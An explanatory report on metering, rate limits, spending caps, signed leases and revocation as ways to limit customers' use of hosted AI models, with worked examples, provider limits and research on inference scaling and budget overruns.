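# Compute budgets and metered access as controls on the use of AI models

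## What it means to meter and cap the use of an AI model

Most people and firms that use a large AI model don't have a copy of it. They send text over the internet to a model on a company's servers. The company counts what each customer uses, charges for it, and refuses service above a limit. Engineers built these counts for billing and to keep servers from overloading. Researchers in AI governance have since considered using the same counts as a safety control, which could limit a customer to a fixed amount of use and require a new decision, by someone who can refuse, before any further use.

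Inference is the use of a model after training. Poleg, in *The 50 Words That Explain AI*, defines it as using the model to generate content in response to a request. One inference is a single run from input to output. A token is the unit of text in which a model reads and writes, which Poleg describes as roughly a syllable. Providers usually bill by the token.

A customer's software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for sending requests and receiving replies. The developer trains the model. The host runs it and may be a different company, as when Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's direct customers advance automatically to higher limits, but customers who use Claude through AWS do not. The customer organisation holds the account and pays the bill. End users, who may be its staff or members of the public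 using its app, write the questions. The developer or the host usually grants permission for this use today, though a regulator could take that role. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on models already in service, distinguishes such roles because each party can cheat in its own way. For instance, a host can lie about which model it is running, and a user can spread requests over many accounts.

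### A laboratory with 20,000 inferences a week

Suppose a biology laboratory is allowed to run 20,000 inferences a week on a hosted model. That averages about two a minute, day and night.

A meter is any mechanism that counts the laboratory's use, whether in requests, tokens, arithmetic operations, time or money, but does not limit it. A rate limit is a ceiling on use per unit of time, here 60 inferences a minute. A budget is the total that the laboratory may spend before it needs a new grant, here the 20,000. A lease is a signed permission that ends after a set time, a set amount of use, or whichever of the two comes first. In a renewal, the party that controls access grants the next budget or lease. In a revocation, it withdraws permission early or refuses to renew it.

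These controls work differently in three situations: a faulty script sends 5,000 requests in ten minutes, a program runs 30 inferences a minute around the clock, and a researcher types one question whose answer would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

| Control | 5,000 requests in ten minutes | 30 a minute, all week | One dangerous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter alone | Counts 5,000 | Counts 302,400 | Counts 1 |
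| Rate limit of 60 a minute | Lets through about 600 and refuses the rest for the time being | No effect | No effect |
| Budget of 20,000 a week | No effect; 15,000 remain | Stops service after about 11 hours | No effect |
| Seven-day lease with no count | No effect | No effect until the lease runs out | No effect |
| Revocation | Stops service once someone notices and acts | Stops service once someone notices and acts | Prevents only later questions |

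A rate limit does little to restrict a patient user's total use. At sixty inferences a minute, a user could run 604,800 in a week, thirty times the laboratory's budget. Commercial rate limits are looser still. OpenAI's developer guide *Rate limits* lists 5,000 requests a minute for the lowest paid tier on the company's main models, so the laboratory could use up its weekly budget in four minutes if the requests were short. A budget has the opposite weakness, since the laboratory can spend it all in such a rush and then have nothing left until the next grant.

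Providers therefore combine the two. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes per-minute ceilings alongside a monthly spending cap, which runs from $500 on the lowest standard tier to $200,000 on the highest. When a customer reaches the cap, service pauses until the first day of the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit sooner. The budget renews each month without anyone's approval. The governance proposals differ mainly in that a remote party would have to act before use could resume.

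The choice of unit matters too, because a count of inferences doesn't show how much computing each job takes. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared several kinds of programming work and found that an agentic coding task consumed on average 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single-round reasoning problem. In agentic coding, a model works through a software task over many steps by running tools and reading the results. A token meter captures that difference far better than a request meter does. Hosts already have token meters. Ansari documents that the large providers return a usage record with each reply, listing the input tokens, the output tokens and, where relevant, the "reasoning" tokens the model generated before its answer.

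### Quantity, content and identity

No quantity control would catch the pathogen question, because a meter measures the amount of use and not its content. A content filter is software that checks the text of the question or the answer and blocks what breaks the host's policy. It could stop the pathogen question on the laboratory's first day, and it would let all 302,400 harmless requests through. Access rules depend on who is asking. A host can verify the laboratory's identity, admit only approved organisations, or reserve certain models for them. OpenAI tells customers that model access and rate limits are separate, and that spending enough to reach a higher tier does not give access to every model.

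*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide for developers whose models prove dangerous after release, makes the same division. It lists limits on how often people may use a model separately from restrictions on particular users, on the model's capabilities, and on the purposes it may serve, with shutdown as the last resort. It recommends filtering for dangerous biological or chemical designs, where a single output may be enough to cause harm, and frequency limits for harms that grow with volume, such as the rapid production of misinformation.

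In one hypothetical case, a company combines a limit on quantity with an exemption based on identity. The company first raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. Programs that let the model act as an agent, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, become usable, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the hourly cap but exempts pre-approved customers such as emergency services.

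Ordinary commercial limits also mix the two. Anthropic may start organisations with little usage history on lower limits to guard against fraud, so the amount a customer can use depends partly on how well the company knows it. OpenAI sets limits for organisations and projects, but not for individual people. It advises customers to cap their own users, with a hard stop or a manual review for anyone who exceeds the cap. "Misuse" has a narrower meaning in these guides than in safety research. OpenAI's leading example is an attacker who floods the API with requests to disrupt the service.

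Thresholds on training compute are a different kind of rule, which places duties on a model's developer according to how many floating-point operations (FLOP) went into training it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That figure does not depend on how much the finished model is used.

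### Why quantity became a governance question

Ignoring use this way made more sense when training largely determined what a model could do. Models can now do more by using more computing power on each problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this technique, inference-time scaling, as letting a model deliberate longer, and measures it by the tokens generated or the lines of reasoning explored.

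Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for the exchange between the two kinds of compute. It works in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is at a tenth of the European threshold. If it gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute, an increase of four orders of magnitude, the formula adds 2.8 orders of magnitude to its equivalent training compute. The model should then perform about as well as one trained with 10<sup>26.8</sup> FLOP, which is well above the threshold. Ord warns against relying too heavily on such formulas, because the benefit of extra inference compute depends on the task. It is largest where a solution is easy to verify, as in some mathematics and programming, and where the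 work takes people a long time.

Later measurements support the general point. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security firm Irregular on hacking tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), AISI reported that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens available, so each doubling of the allowance added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved around 8% of AISI's tasks only when the allowance rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so a $500 monthly cap would pay for about fifty attempts. Irregular let its models take 1,000 turns per attempt. If each turn is one inference, the laboratory's weekly 20,000 inferences would cover twenty attempts.

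A later AISI analysis, *More compute, more capability* (2026), measured hacking tasks by how long a skilled person would need to complete them, and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the allowance from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to about fourteen. The underlying study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. It found substantial gains from larger allowances in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics, command-line computing and expert-level academic questions, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large allowances. On a set of medical conversations, however, every model's scores levelled off within the usual allowance.

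Other studies also suggest that the benefit of extra tokens levels off. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked the token use of AI agents assigned to improve other models through further training. On a set of school mathematics problems, the first half of the agent's tokens produced about 90% of the improvement, and the remaining 11 million or so added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agent used extra tokens to refine its initial strategy, even when the task called for a different one. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found no higher success rate on coding problems that consumed more tokens, but this is weaker evidence against the value of extra tokens, because agents use more tokens on hard problems and also fail them more often. Together, the results suggest that the size of an allowance can change what a model achieves, but that the effect varies greatly with the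 task and the model.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) concludes that any measure of performance based on compute should include inference. Ord sees a difficulty in counting inference toward a regulatory threshold. Training thresholds regulate dangerous objects, but a threshold that included inference would regulate dangerous uses of them, because the same model would fall above or below it depending on how someone ran it. A budget avoids part of this problem because it applies to a customer's account and doesn't change how the model is classified, though somebody still has to decide how much use is too much.

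### Where the idea came from, and where a meter can sit

One of the idea's two main sources is *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which argued that developers could let people use a model without giving them the files needed to alter or copy it. The early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. Shevlane listed quotas on each user's queries as one of the controls. The quotas were also meant to hinder distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

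The other source is a set of proposals for the firms that rent out computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares these firms to airlines, which check passengers' identities and deny boarding when the rules require it. Compute providers could likewise secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers report and restrict those who break the rules. Their billing data and basic technical data would probably show whether a job was training or inference and how much compute it used, without access to the customer's code or data. The paper focuses on large-scale computing and excludes ready-made model services. Ansari extends the argument to inference, noting that training customers are few, large and easy to identify, whereas inference involves a very large number of small requests, many of them sent by programs.

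A meter can sit on the provider's server, where the host counts each request as it arrives. Shevlane judged this the most secure option, since the user has no copy of the model to tamper with. A meter can also sit inside a sealed model on the user's machine, where the software must keep the count. For such local copies, Shevlane considered licence keys that expire, but cautioned that this approach would be less secure and would leave the developer no direct way to monitor use.

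The last place a meter could go is the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a proposed design in which small circuits hold a usage allowance that falls with each authorised computation, but judges that on-chip metering still needs research and development. Such a meter would count arithmetic operations, so anyone who wanted to limit the laboratory to 20,000 inferences would first have to convert that limit into operations. The number would depend on the size of the model and the length of each reply.

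## Counting and capping use on the provider's servers

When a model runs on the host's own servers, the host can count every request and refuse any of them. The host identifies the sender, decides whether to accept the request, runs the model, and records the final usage on the sender's account when the reply is complete.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes this path at the payments company PayPal, which built a gateway, a server that stands between its 12,000 developers and more than 100 models from several providers. PayPal is a customer of outside model providers, but its gateway runs the same kinds of checks as a provider.

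A developer's program sends the gateway a prompt and an internal credential. The gateway verifies the credential, finds the requested model in its catalogue and checks whether the developer may use it. It then compares the developer's spending so far with each budget that applies. If any budget has run out, the gateway refuses the request without running the model. Otherwise it forwards the prompt, and a filter reads the token counts as the reply streams back. After the reply ends, the gateway multiplies those counts by the model's prices and adds the result to the developer's total. In a benchmark with a simulated model, the gateway added a median delay of 4 milliseconds before the reply began.

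A host also has to decide what happens when part of this system fails. At PayPal, requests stop if the service that checks access and budgets goes down, but they continue if the service that collects statistics does. PayPal's gateway first kept usage records in a queue in memory and silently lost them when the queue filled up, a server shut down or a client disconnected early. PayPal's engineers moved the records to the log that the gateway's proxy software writes for every connection, so a crash now loses only a few seconds of entries.

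### What to count

The unit of account determines which customers reach a limit first. AWS uses a weighted token count on Bedrock, its service for hosted models. As AWS explains in *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, one output token uses up between 1 and 15 tokens of a customer's quota, depending on the model. In November 2026 the rate was 10 for Claude Opus 5.5 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Input that the server reads from a cache uses up no quota at all. (A cache keeps the processed form of text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as a long set of instructions.)

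The table applies three units to three hypothetical jobs.

| Job | Requests | All tokens | AWS quota at a rate of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 2,000 short messages, each with 200 input and 10 output tokens | 2,000 | 420,000 | 600,000 |
| Run a coding agent for 100 steps, each with 50,000 input tokens (45,000 from the cache) and 1,000 output tokens | 100 | 5,100,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Solve 20 hard problems, each with 1,000 input and 30,000 output tokens | 20 | 620,000 | 6,020,000 |

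A limit on requests would stop the message sorter first, a limit on raw tokens would stop the coding agent first, and AWS's weighted quota would stop the problem solver first.

Most of the problem solver's output may be reasoning tokens, which the customer never sees. If only 500 of each 30,000 output tokens were visible, a meter that left out the hidden ones would count 30,000 tokens for the whole job instead of 620,000. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* tells customers that the output allowance they set for each request must cover both reasoning tokens and visible text.

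Hosts also differ in how they count cached input. Anthropic doesn't count cached reads towards its standard per-minute input limits, so a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute can process 10 million if four-fifths of the input is cached. In 2025, Anthropic counted a cached token as a tenth of a token on its Priority Tier, a service level with its own capacity. Exempting cached input leaves a lot of computing uncounted. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Token-as-a-Utility* that, for a sample job on a small model, a cached input token used 64% as much computing as a fresh one, because the model reads the stored text again for every new token it writes.

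The number of tokens in a text also depends on its language. Aun and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same text took up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. Customers with equal token budgets may therefore get very different amounts of work done.

Processor time might look like the fairest unit, but it depends on who else is using the server. A server generates text for many customers at once, in a batch. At each step it reads the model's weights, which are its learned parameters, from memory once for the whole batch. It reads each request's stored context separately. Aun and colleagues write the memory traffic for one generated token as

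traffic per token = W/n + K

where W is the size of the weights, n is the number of requests in the batch and K is the size of one request's stored context. Suppose W is 8 gigabytes and K is 0.25 gigabytes. Thirty-two requests served together need 8 + 32 × 0.25 = 16 gigabytes of traffic per step. Served one at a time, they need 32 × 8.25 = 264 gigabytes to produce the same text.

Aun and colleagues use this difference to prove that no meter can produce charges that simultaneously add up across requests, stay independent of other customers' traffic and exactly match the resources used. A token count does not provide the exact match. That is acceptable for a limit on what a customer can obtain, since an allowance shouldn't shrink because the server is quiet, but it means nobody can convert a token budget into an exact compute budget.

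A spending cap combines all these quantities through the price list and can cover several models. But a fixed dollar cap permits more use whenever the provider cuts its prices.

### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with an algorithm called the token bucket. The "tokens" in the name are credits, which may stand for requests, units of text or anything else the host counts. The bucket holds at most b credits and gains r credits a minute until it is full. When a request that needs c credits arrives, the server checks whether the bucket holds at least c. If so, it removes c credits and admits the request. If not, the customer has to wait.

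The bucket starts with at most b credits and gains at most rt over t minutes, and its level never falls below zero. Therefore

use over t minutes ≤ b + rt

A token bucket's capacity b limits bursts, and its refill rate r limits long-run use. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which is equivalent to using a very small bucket.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account) has a limit of 30,000 input tokens a minute. That rate permits 43.2 million tokens over a day and about 1.3 billion over thirty days, plus whatever the bucket held at the start.

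A host could hold the biology laboratory to its 20,000 inferences a week just by limiting it to two requests a minute, but then the laboratory could never run a large job in an afternoon. Setting r to zero makes b the customer's total budget, because the bucket never refills. A host that wants to control both bursts and totals can check each request against two buckets, one that refills and one that does not.

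Providers also limit how fast traffic may grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every fifteen minutes. Anthropic's "ramp limit" allows traffic to rise a set amount above the customer's recent peak. These rules protect servers from sudden load and have little effect on a customer's total monthly use.

### Reserving first and settling afterwards

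A host can count the input when a request arrives, but it doesn't know how long the reply will be, so it can't calculate the request's total use until the request ends. This causes problems when several requests run at once.

Suppose a budget has 10,000 tokens left and a program sends twenty requests at once, each of which will use 9,000. The server checks each request against the recorded balance, which still shows 10,000 because none of the requests has finished, so it admits all twenty. Together they use 180,000 tokens.

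Reserve-and-settle accounting closes this gap. Before the model runs, the server subtracts the most that the request could cost, which is the input plus the maximum output the customer has allowed. If the balance is too small, the server refuses the request. When the reply ends, the server works out the actual cost and returns the difference. At every moment,

settled costs + outstanding reservations ≤ budget

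If each of the twenty requests reserves 10,000 tokens, the first takes the whole balance and the server refuses the other nineteen. The first request ends up using 9,000 tokens, and the server returns the remaining 1,000 to the budget.

The guarantee holds only if the reservation is at least as large as the final cost and the server checks the balance and subtracts from it in one indivisible step. If these were separate steps, two requests could read the same balance before either had changed it.

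In an example from AWS, a request has 4,000 input tokens that count toward the quota and allows up to 32,000 output tokens, so AWS first deducts 36,000 tokens from the quota. The model then writes only 1,000 tokens. Each output token counts as five, so the final deduction is 9,000 tokens (4,000 + 5 × 1,000), and AWS returns the other 27,000 to the quota.

Large reservations hold capacity that nobody uses. In an example from AWS's *TPM RPM quota monitoring dashboard for Amazon Bedrock*, a customer sends 1,000 tokens of input and leaves the output allowance at its default of 64,000 tokens. AWS reserves 65,000 tokens, but the reply is only 100 tokens long. A customer with a quota of 200,000 tokens a minute could start only three such requests at once.

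A reservation can also be too small to cover the final charge. In AWS's second example, the customer cuts the output allowance to 1,250 tokens, so AWS reserves 5,250. The final charge is again 9,000, because AWS counts each possible output token once when it reserves and each actual one five times when it settles. Covering the worst case would have required a reservation of 4,000 + 5 × 1,250 = 10,250. AWS adjusts the count while the reply is in progress, and its quota refills every minute, so the shortfall is soon made up. A fixed budget does not refill, so the host would have to reserve at the full rate.

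Other services handle the unknown length of a reply differently. OpenAI counts the larger of the output allowance and an estimate based on the length of the request, and it also counts failed requests toward the per-minute limit. For its output limit, Anthropic ignores the allowance and counts output tokens as the model produces them. According to *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, AWS stops the model mid-reply if the output quota runs out on a second Bedrock endpoint (an address to which customers send requests). This keeps the count close to the limit, but the customer may pay for an incomplete reply.

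### Windows and nested budgets

Every renewable limit needs a rule for when the count starts again. A calendar window resets at a fixed time. Google, for example, resets its daily request quotas for the Gemini models at midnight Pacific time, so a customer can use a full day's quota just before midnight and another just after. A rolling window prevents this doubling because it counts use over a fixed period ending at the present.

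Google limits short-term spending over a rolling window. Some customers on its lowest paid tier can spend no more than $10 in any ten minutes. At that pace, they would reach the tier's monthly cap of $250 in a little over four hours.

The published limits of three providers show how differently they combine these controls.

| | Anthropic, 1 December 2026 | Google, 27 July 2026 | OpenAI, 5 December 2026 |
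|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider counts | Requests, uncached input tokens and output tokens per minute | Requests and input tokens per minute, requests per day, and spending per ten minutes | Requests and tokens per minute or per day, with separate units for images and audio |
| Example of a short-term limit | Claude Fable 5.2, lowest standard tier: 4,000 requests, 500,000 input and 100,000 output tokens a minute | $10 per ten minutes on Tier 1 and $200 on Tiers 2 and 3 | Customers see each model's figures in their account settings |
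| Highest listed tier | Claude Fable 5.2: 13,000 requests, 4 million input and 800,000 output tokens a minute | $200 per ten minutes | Customers see each model's figures in their account settings |
| Monthly cap | $500, $1,000 or $200,000, by tier | $250, $2,000, or $20,000 to more than $100,000, by tier | An approved limit for each organisation |

Most providers also let customers nest budgets, so that an organisation has one limit and each project or user within it has another. A request goes ahead only if it fits within every budget that applies to it. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. The workspace limits may add up to more than the organisation's limit, but the organisation's limit still applies.

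If each AI agent has its own budget and there is no overall limit, total use can grow with the number of agents. Microsoft's *Cost controls overview (preview)* (2026) describes how an administrator can give a group of agents one shared budget or give each agent the full amount. Fifty agents with 10 million tokens each could together use 500 million.

Separate limits for different models and services add up in the same way. AWS gives its two Bedrock endpoints independent quotas, even when both lead to the same model. Anthropic sets separate limits for batch jobs, which customers submit for later processing, and one batch may contain 100,000 requests, equal to five weeks of the laboratory's allowance. To cap a customer's total use, the host must count use across every model and every way of reaching it, and even then it will miss any use through a second account.

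PayPal's gateway counts and caps use by the company's own staff. It keeps running totals of each person's use of each model by day, week or month, and adds up the totals that each budget covers. A new monthly budget therefore applies at once to everything the person has spent since the month began. When a budget for one group of models runs out, the person can still use the others.

### Alerts and hard stops

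A budget may trigger a notification without stopping requests. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes older documentation under which requests kept running after a project had passed its monthly budget. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, as of November 2026 the company offers both alerts, which send a notification while traffic continues, and hard limits, which make requests fail. PayPal typically sends a warning email at 90% of an allowance and blocks further use at 100%.

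Even hard stops can let spending run a little over the limit. OpenAI warns that recorded spending can do so because it takes time for all parts of its system to register that a customer has reached the limit. Microsoft lets the request that crosses the threshold finish. Google Cloud compares the cap with estimated costs because full billing data can take more than a day to arrive (*Manage spend cap budgets*). Requests already in progress finish, and the customer pays for the excess.

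A small overshoot is acceptable when a cap is meant to control a company's bill, but less acceptable when it is a safety limit, especially if a customer can start thousands of requests just before the cap takes effect.

Who can remove the cap matters more than these small overshoots. A Google Cloud customer with the right permissions can lift its own cap, which then stays off for the rest of the month unless someone raises the amount. OpenAI's customers can also raise or remove the limits they set. Such controls protect customers from their own mistakes. The caps that providers attach to each tier are closer to what the governance proposals require. Anthropic's customers can choose a lower spending limit, but they can't exceed their tier's cap unless Anthropic moves them to a higher tier.

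### Sixty-three overruns

The best collection of evidence on how caps fail comes from software that customers run themselves. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which AI agents spent more than their users intended. The cases involve 21 frameworks (software packages for building agents).

Khan searched popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, for reports containing phrases such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". The search produced 167 candidates, and Khan kept 110. These were the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 reports in which a project's maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken control, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases. A second person labelled the reports independently, and agreement was high, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by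 chance.

Of the 110 reports, 27 involved programs that kept retrying or repeating a call, and 22 concerned costs that users could not see properly. In 13, the text sent to the model kept growing, and in 12 the framework had no working budget at all. Another 11 involved an agent that handed work to several other agents at once. The remaining 25 concerned storage, images and settings that the software silently dropped. These groupings are rough because the two raters agreed only moderately (0.44) on which cause applied.

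One user lost about $2,150, the largest loss reported. Another lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Maintainers often fixed such faults within a day or two of a report, but Khan found no case in which anyone prevented the overrun before a user paid for it. The catalogue does not measure how common overruns are, because Khan searched for projects and reports that mentioned them.

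Khan's proposed fix reserves a cautious estimate of each call's cost before sending it, and refuses any call that doesn't fit the remaining budget. As a further safeguard, the program holds its budget as an object that the programming language Rust doesn't let it copy, so code that would let two agents spend the same money does not compile.

One experiment reproduced the overspending that can occur when several agents check a shared budget at the same time. An ordinary program without a lock overspent in all 30 runs. Neither a Python program that locked the balance during each check nor the Rust version overspent in any run. Reservation and locking are therefore enough to stop the overspending. The Rust safeguard is useful because programmers sometimes forget the lock.

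Existing tools did worse in a related test with a cap of about half a cent. Limits on the number of steps overshot badly, with a worst case of 1,395% of the cap. Tools that tracked dollars but checked the total only after each call let one excessive call through before stopping.

The default estimate in Khan's software reserves four to six times the actual cost. A more precise method comes close to the true figure but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call. Khan also excludes reasoning models from the guarantee, arguing that providers bill for hidden tokens beyond the output limit. This varies by provider. OpenAI's current output limit includes reasoning tokens, so a reservation based on that limit should hold.

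The fix protects a customer who wants to stay within budget, but it runs in the customer's own program, so a customer who wanted to exceed the limit could remove it. To enforce a limit against the customer's wishes, the host has to apply the same reserve-and-settle logic on its own servers.

### A second meter in the serving engine

A gateway meter can also be wrong, for example if it loses a record or a request reaches the model by another route. Aun and colleagues propose checking it against a second meter inside the serving engine, the software that runs the model on the processors.

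One design uses two meters. The gateway meter authenticates the customer, reserves part of the budget and records the token counts. The witness meter records what the gateway can't observe, including how many requests shared the batch, how long the engine spent reading the prompt and writing the reply, and whether it interrupted the request. The system compares the two meters for every request. The token counts must match exactly, and the estimates of resource use must agree within a declared margin. Each request leaves one permanent record, which the parties can use to recalculate a disputed bill.

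The design measures consumption in a common unit, defined as the work of generating one token with a particular 8-billion-parameter model under fixed conditions, including a batch of 32 requests. Published coefficients convert the token counts of any other model into that unit. A separate adjustment accounts for the actual batch size, so other people's traffic does not change the customer's recorded consumption.

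Aun and colleagues tested the accounting with measurements from three graphics processors and a simulation based on them. Plain token counts mispriced customers by a factor of 7.36. The common unit reduced this to 2.39, and the adjustment for batch size reduced it to 1.06. These figures support the method of measuring cost, but they don't show how often the second meter would catch a missing or false record in a working service.

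Comparing the engine's records with the gateway's should expose accidental faults, since a request that appears only in the engine's records would stand out. The comparison offers less protection against a dishonest host, which controls both meters and could alter them together. Aun and colleagues note that customers already find it hard to detect an inflated token count or a substituted model. A regulator or developer that relied on a host's records would need separate assurance about the software that produced them.

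## Renewing and withdrawing a budget from a distance

A host that both runs the model and sets the customer's limit can enforce a change at the next request. This is harder when a developer sets limits for a separate host, a regulator sets them for a developer, or the model runs on the customer's own machine. The issuer, the party that grants the budget, must then send its permission to the system that runs the model. A lease lets the issuer do this without constant contact.

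### A lease, step by step

Suppose the biology laboratory now runs its model on a machine in its own building, and a distant issuer allows it 20,000 inferences a week. A renewal could work like this:

1. The laboratory's system generates a fresh random number, known as a nonce. It sends the issuer this number, its identity and its counter, which shows how many inferences it has ever run. It signs the request with a secret key that only it holds.
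2. The issuer checks the signature, compares the counter with its own records and decides whether to renew.
3. If the answer is yes, the issuer writes a lease that contains the system's identity, a limit, an expiry date and the nonce, and signs it with its own secret key.
4. The system verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, which it already has, and checks that the identity and the nonce are its own.
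5. The system counts down with each inference. It stops at the limit or the expiry date, whichever comes first, unless it has obtained a new lease.

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one digit of the message has changed.

Each part of the exchange prevents a different kind of cheating.

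| Part | What the laboratory could do without it |
|---|---|
| Identity | Copy one lease to ten machines and run 200,000 inferences |
| Counter | Hide the fact that its count has gone backwards since the last renewal |
| Nonce | Present the same lease twice and get 20,000 inferences each time |
| Limit | Run the model at full speed until the expiry date |
| Expiry date | Save its inferences and use them long after the issuer has stopped renewing |
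| Issuer's signature | Write its own lease, or change 20,000 to 2,000,000 |

A renewal works better if it states the limit as a ceiling on the counter, such as "up to 60,000", rather than as an addition, such as "20,000 more". If a reply goes missing, the issuer can then resend the same ceiling without granting a second allowance.

The protocol assumes that the laboratory can't alter the counting software or restore an earlier copy of that software's memory. If the laboratory owns the machine, this requires protected hardware such as an enclave.

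Some commercial products already send similar reports. Microsoft sells AI models in containers, software packages that customers run on their own machines. Each container sends Microsoft its identity, the name of its meter, the quantity used and the time, but none of the customer's data. If the customer has exceeded its quota, the container returns the status "OutOfQuota".

### Three ways to end access

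The fastest way to end access is to require the issuer's approval before each inference, so that a refusal takes effect immediately. This is easy for a hosted service, where the check runs in the same place as the model. On a machine elsewhere, every inference would depend on the network and the issuer's servers, and the issuer would learn exactly when the laboratory was working.

The issuer can also just refuse to renew. The laboratory then continues until its current lease ends.

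A third option is for the issuer to send a revocation message, which instructs the system to stop before the lease ends. This works only if the message arrives, and the laboratory can block it because it controls its own network connection. A system that receives nothing can't distinguish a blocked message from one that was never sent. If it keeps running, anyone who can block the message can defeat the revocation.

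Under a lease, the system needs a new message from the issuer to continue, so a customer who blocks the issuer's messages loses access when the lease expires. Revocation messages are still worth sending because many customers won't block them, but the issuer should plan for cases where they never arrive.

### How much use remains after a decision to revoke

Let B be the number of inferences left in the lease, v the system's maximum speed and T the time left before the lease expires. The laboratory can't run more than B inferences, because the system stops at the limit. It also can't run more than v × T, because the lease would expire first. Therefore

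use after the decision ≤ min(B, v × T)

Suppose the laboratory's machine can run up to 200 inferences an hour, and the issuer decides to revoke access just after granting a lease. The table shows the result for three lease lengths, with the weekly budget divided evenly.

| Lease | Budget (B) | Maximum speed × time (v × T) | Use still possible | Longest outage the lease can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
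| One week | 20,000 | 33,600 | 20,000 | One week |
| One day | 2,857 | 4,800 | 2,857 | One day |
| One hour | 119 | 200 | 119 | One hour |

The budget is the tighter limit in all three rows, but speed can become the tighter limit later in a lease. If the laboratory has 12,000 inferences and two days left, it can run only 9,600 of them.

The formula counts only inferences run after the decision to revoke, which may come long after the misuse began. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case of a destabilised government, the company learns of the misuse from investigative journalists. If the issuer takes three weeks to notice misuse, the laboratory can run 60,000 inferences before then with either weekly or daily leases. It can then run up to 20,000 more on a weekly lease or 2,857 more on a daily one. Daily leases would therefore cut the maximum total by about a fifth, from 80,000 to about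 62,900. The percentage reduction would be larger if the issuer detected the misuse sooner.

### When the issuer is offline

Short leases also make honest users more dependent on the issuer. If the issuer is offline for longer than the time left on a laboratory's lease, the laboratory has to stop work even though nobody has decided to stop it.

A system should renew its lease early, because one that waits until the last minute will lose access during even a brief outage. If the laboratory renews a one-day lease every hour, it normally has at least 23 hours left when an outage begins. The same margin delays revocation, because the laboratory can normally keep working for at least 23 hours after the issuer decides to end its access.

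Backup servers reduce the need for this extra time. The chipmaker NVIDIA licenses software that divides a graphics processor among several virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine). Customers can run up to nine licence servers on their own premises, and a backup takes over if the main server fails. These servers don't need to contact NVIDIA, because the customer downloads a licence file that is valid for three years.

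Long leases can cause shortages too. NVIDIA (2025) warns that when a virtual machine shuts down improperly, its licence can remain unavailable to others for seven days. Customers who often start and stop machines may run out of licences, so NVIDIA advises them to shorten the lease.

### Failing closed, failing open and grace periods

A system fails closed if it stops when it can't reach the issuer, and fails open if it continues. A grace period is a compromise in which the system continues for a fixed time and then stops.

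F5's *License enforcement and usage reporting* describes a commercial licence check with a long grace period. The check is part of AI Gateway, software that manages a company's traffic to AI models. At startup, AI Gateway reads a licence file, and it won't run if the licence is missing or invalid. Every hour, it checks the expiry date and logs a warning if the licence will soon expire, or an error if it already has. It also sends its usage data and licence to F5 for verification.

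If the licence check fails at startup, the gateway doesn't accept requests. If the gateway later can't connect, or F5's service fails to verify the licence, the gateway logs an error but keeps working. After seven days it logs an error every minute, and after thirty days it stops accepting new requests.

Two other products allow much less time. Microsoft's containers for extracting text and tables from documents report usage every 10 to 15 minutes and stop answering requests after ten failed attempts to connect, according to *Install and run containers*. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* says that a virtual machine without a licence starts at full speed and slows down after 20 minutes. After 24 hours, it can no longer use CUDA, the NVIDIA software that many AI programs need to run on a graphics processor.

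If the laboratory's system followed the same rules, it could run the following numbers of inferences without contact.

| Product | When service stops | Inferences possible at 200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| F5 AI Gateway | After 30 days | 144,000 |
| NVIDIA virtual graphics processor | After 24 hours, with reduced performance after 20 minutes | Fewer than 4,800 |
| Microsoft document containers | After about 100 to 150 minutes | About 330 to 500 |

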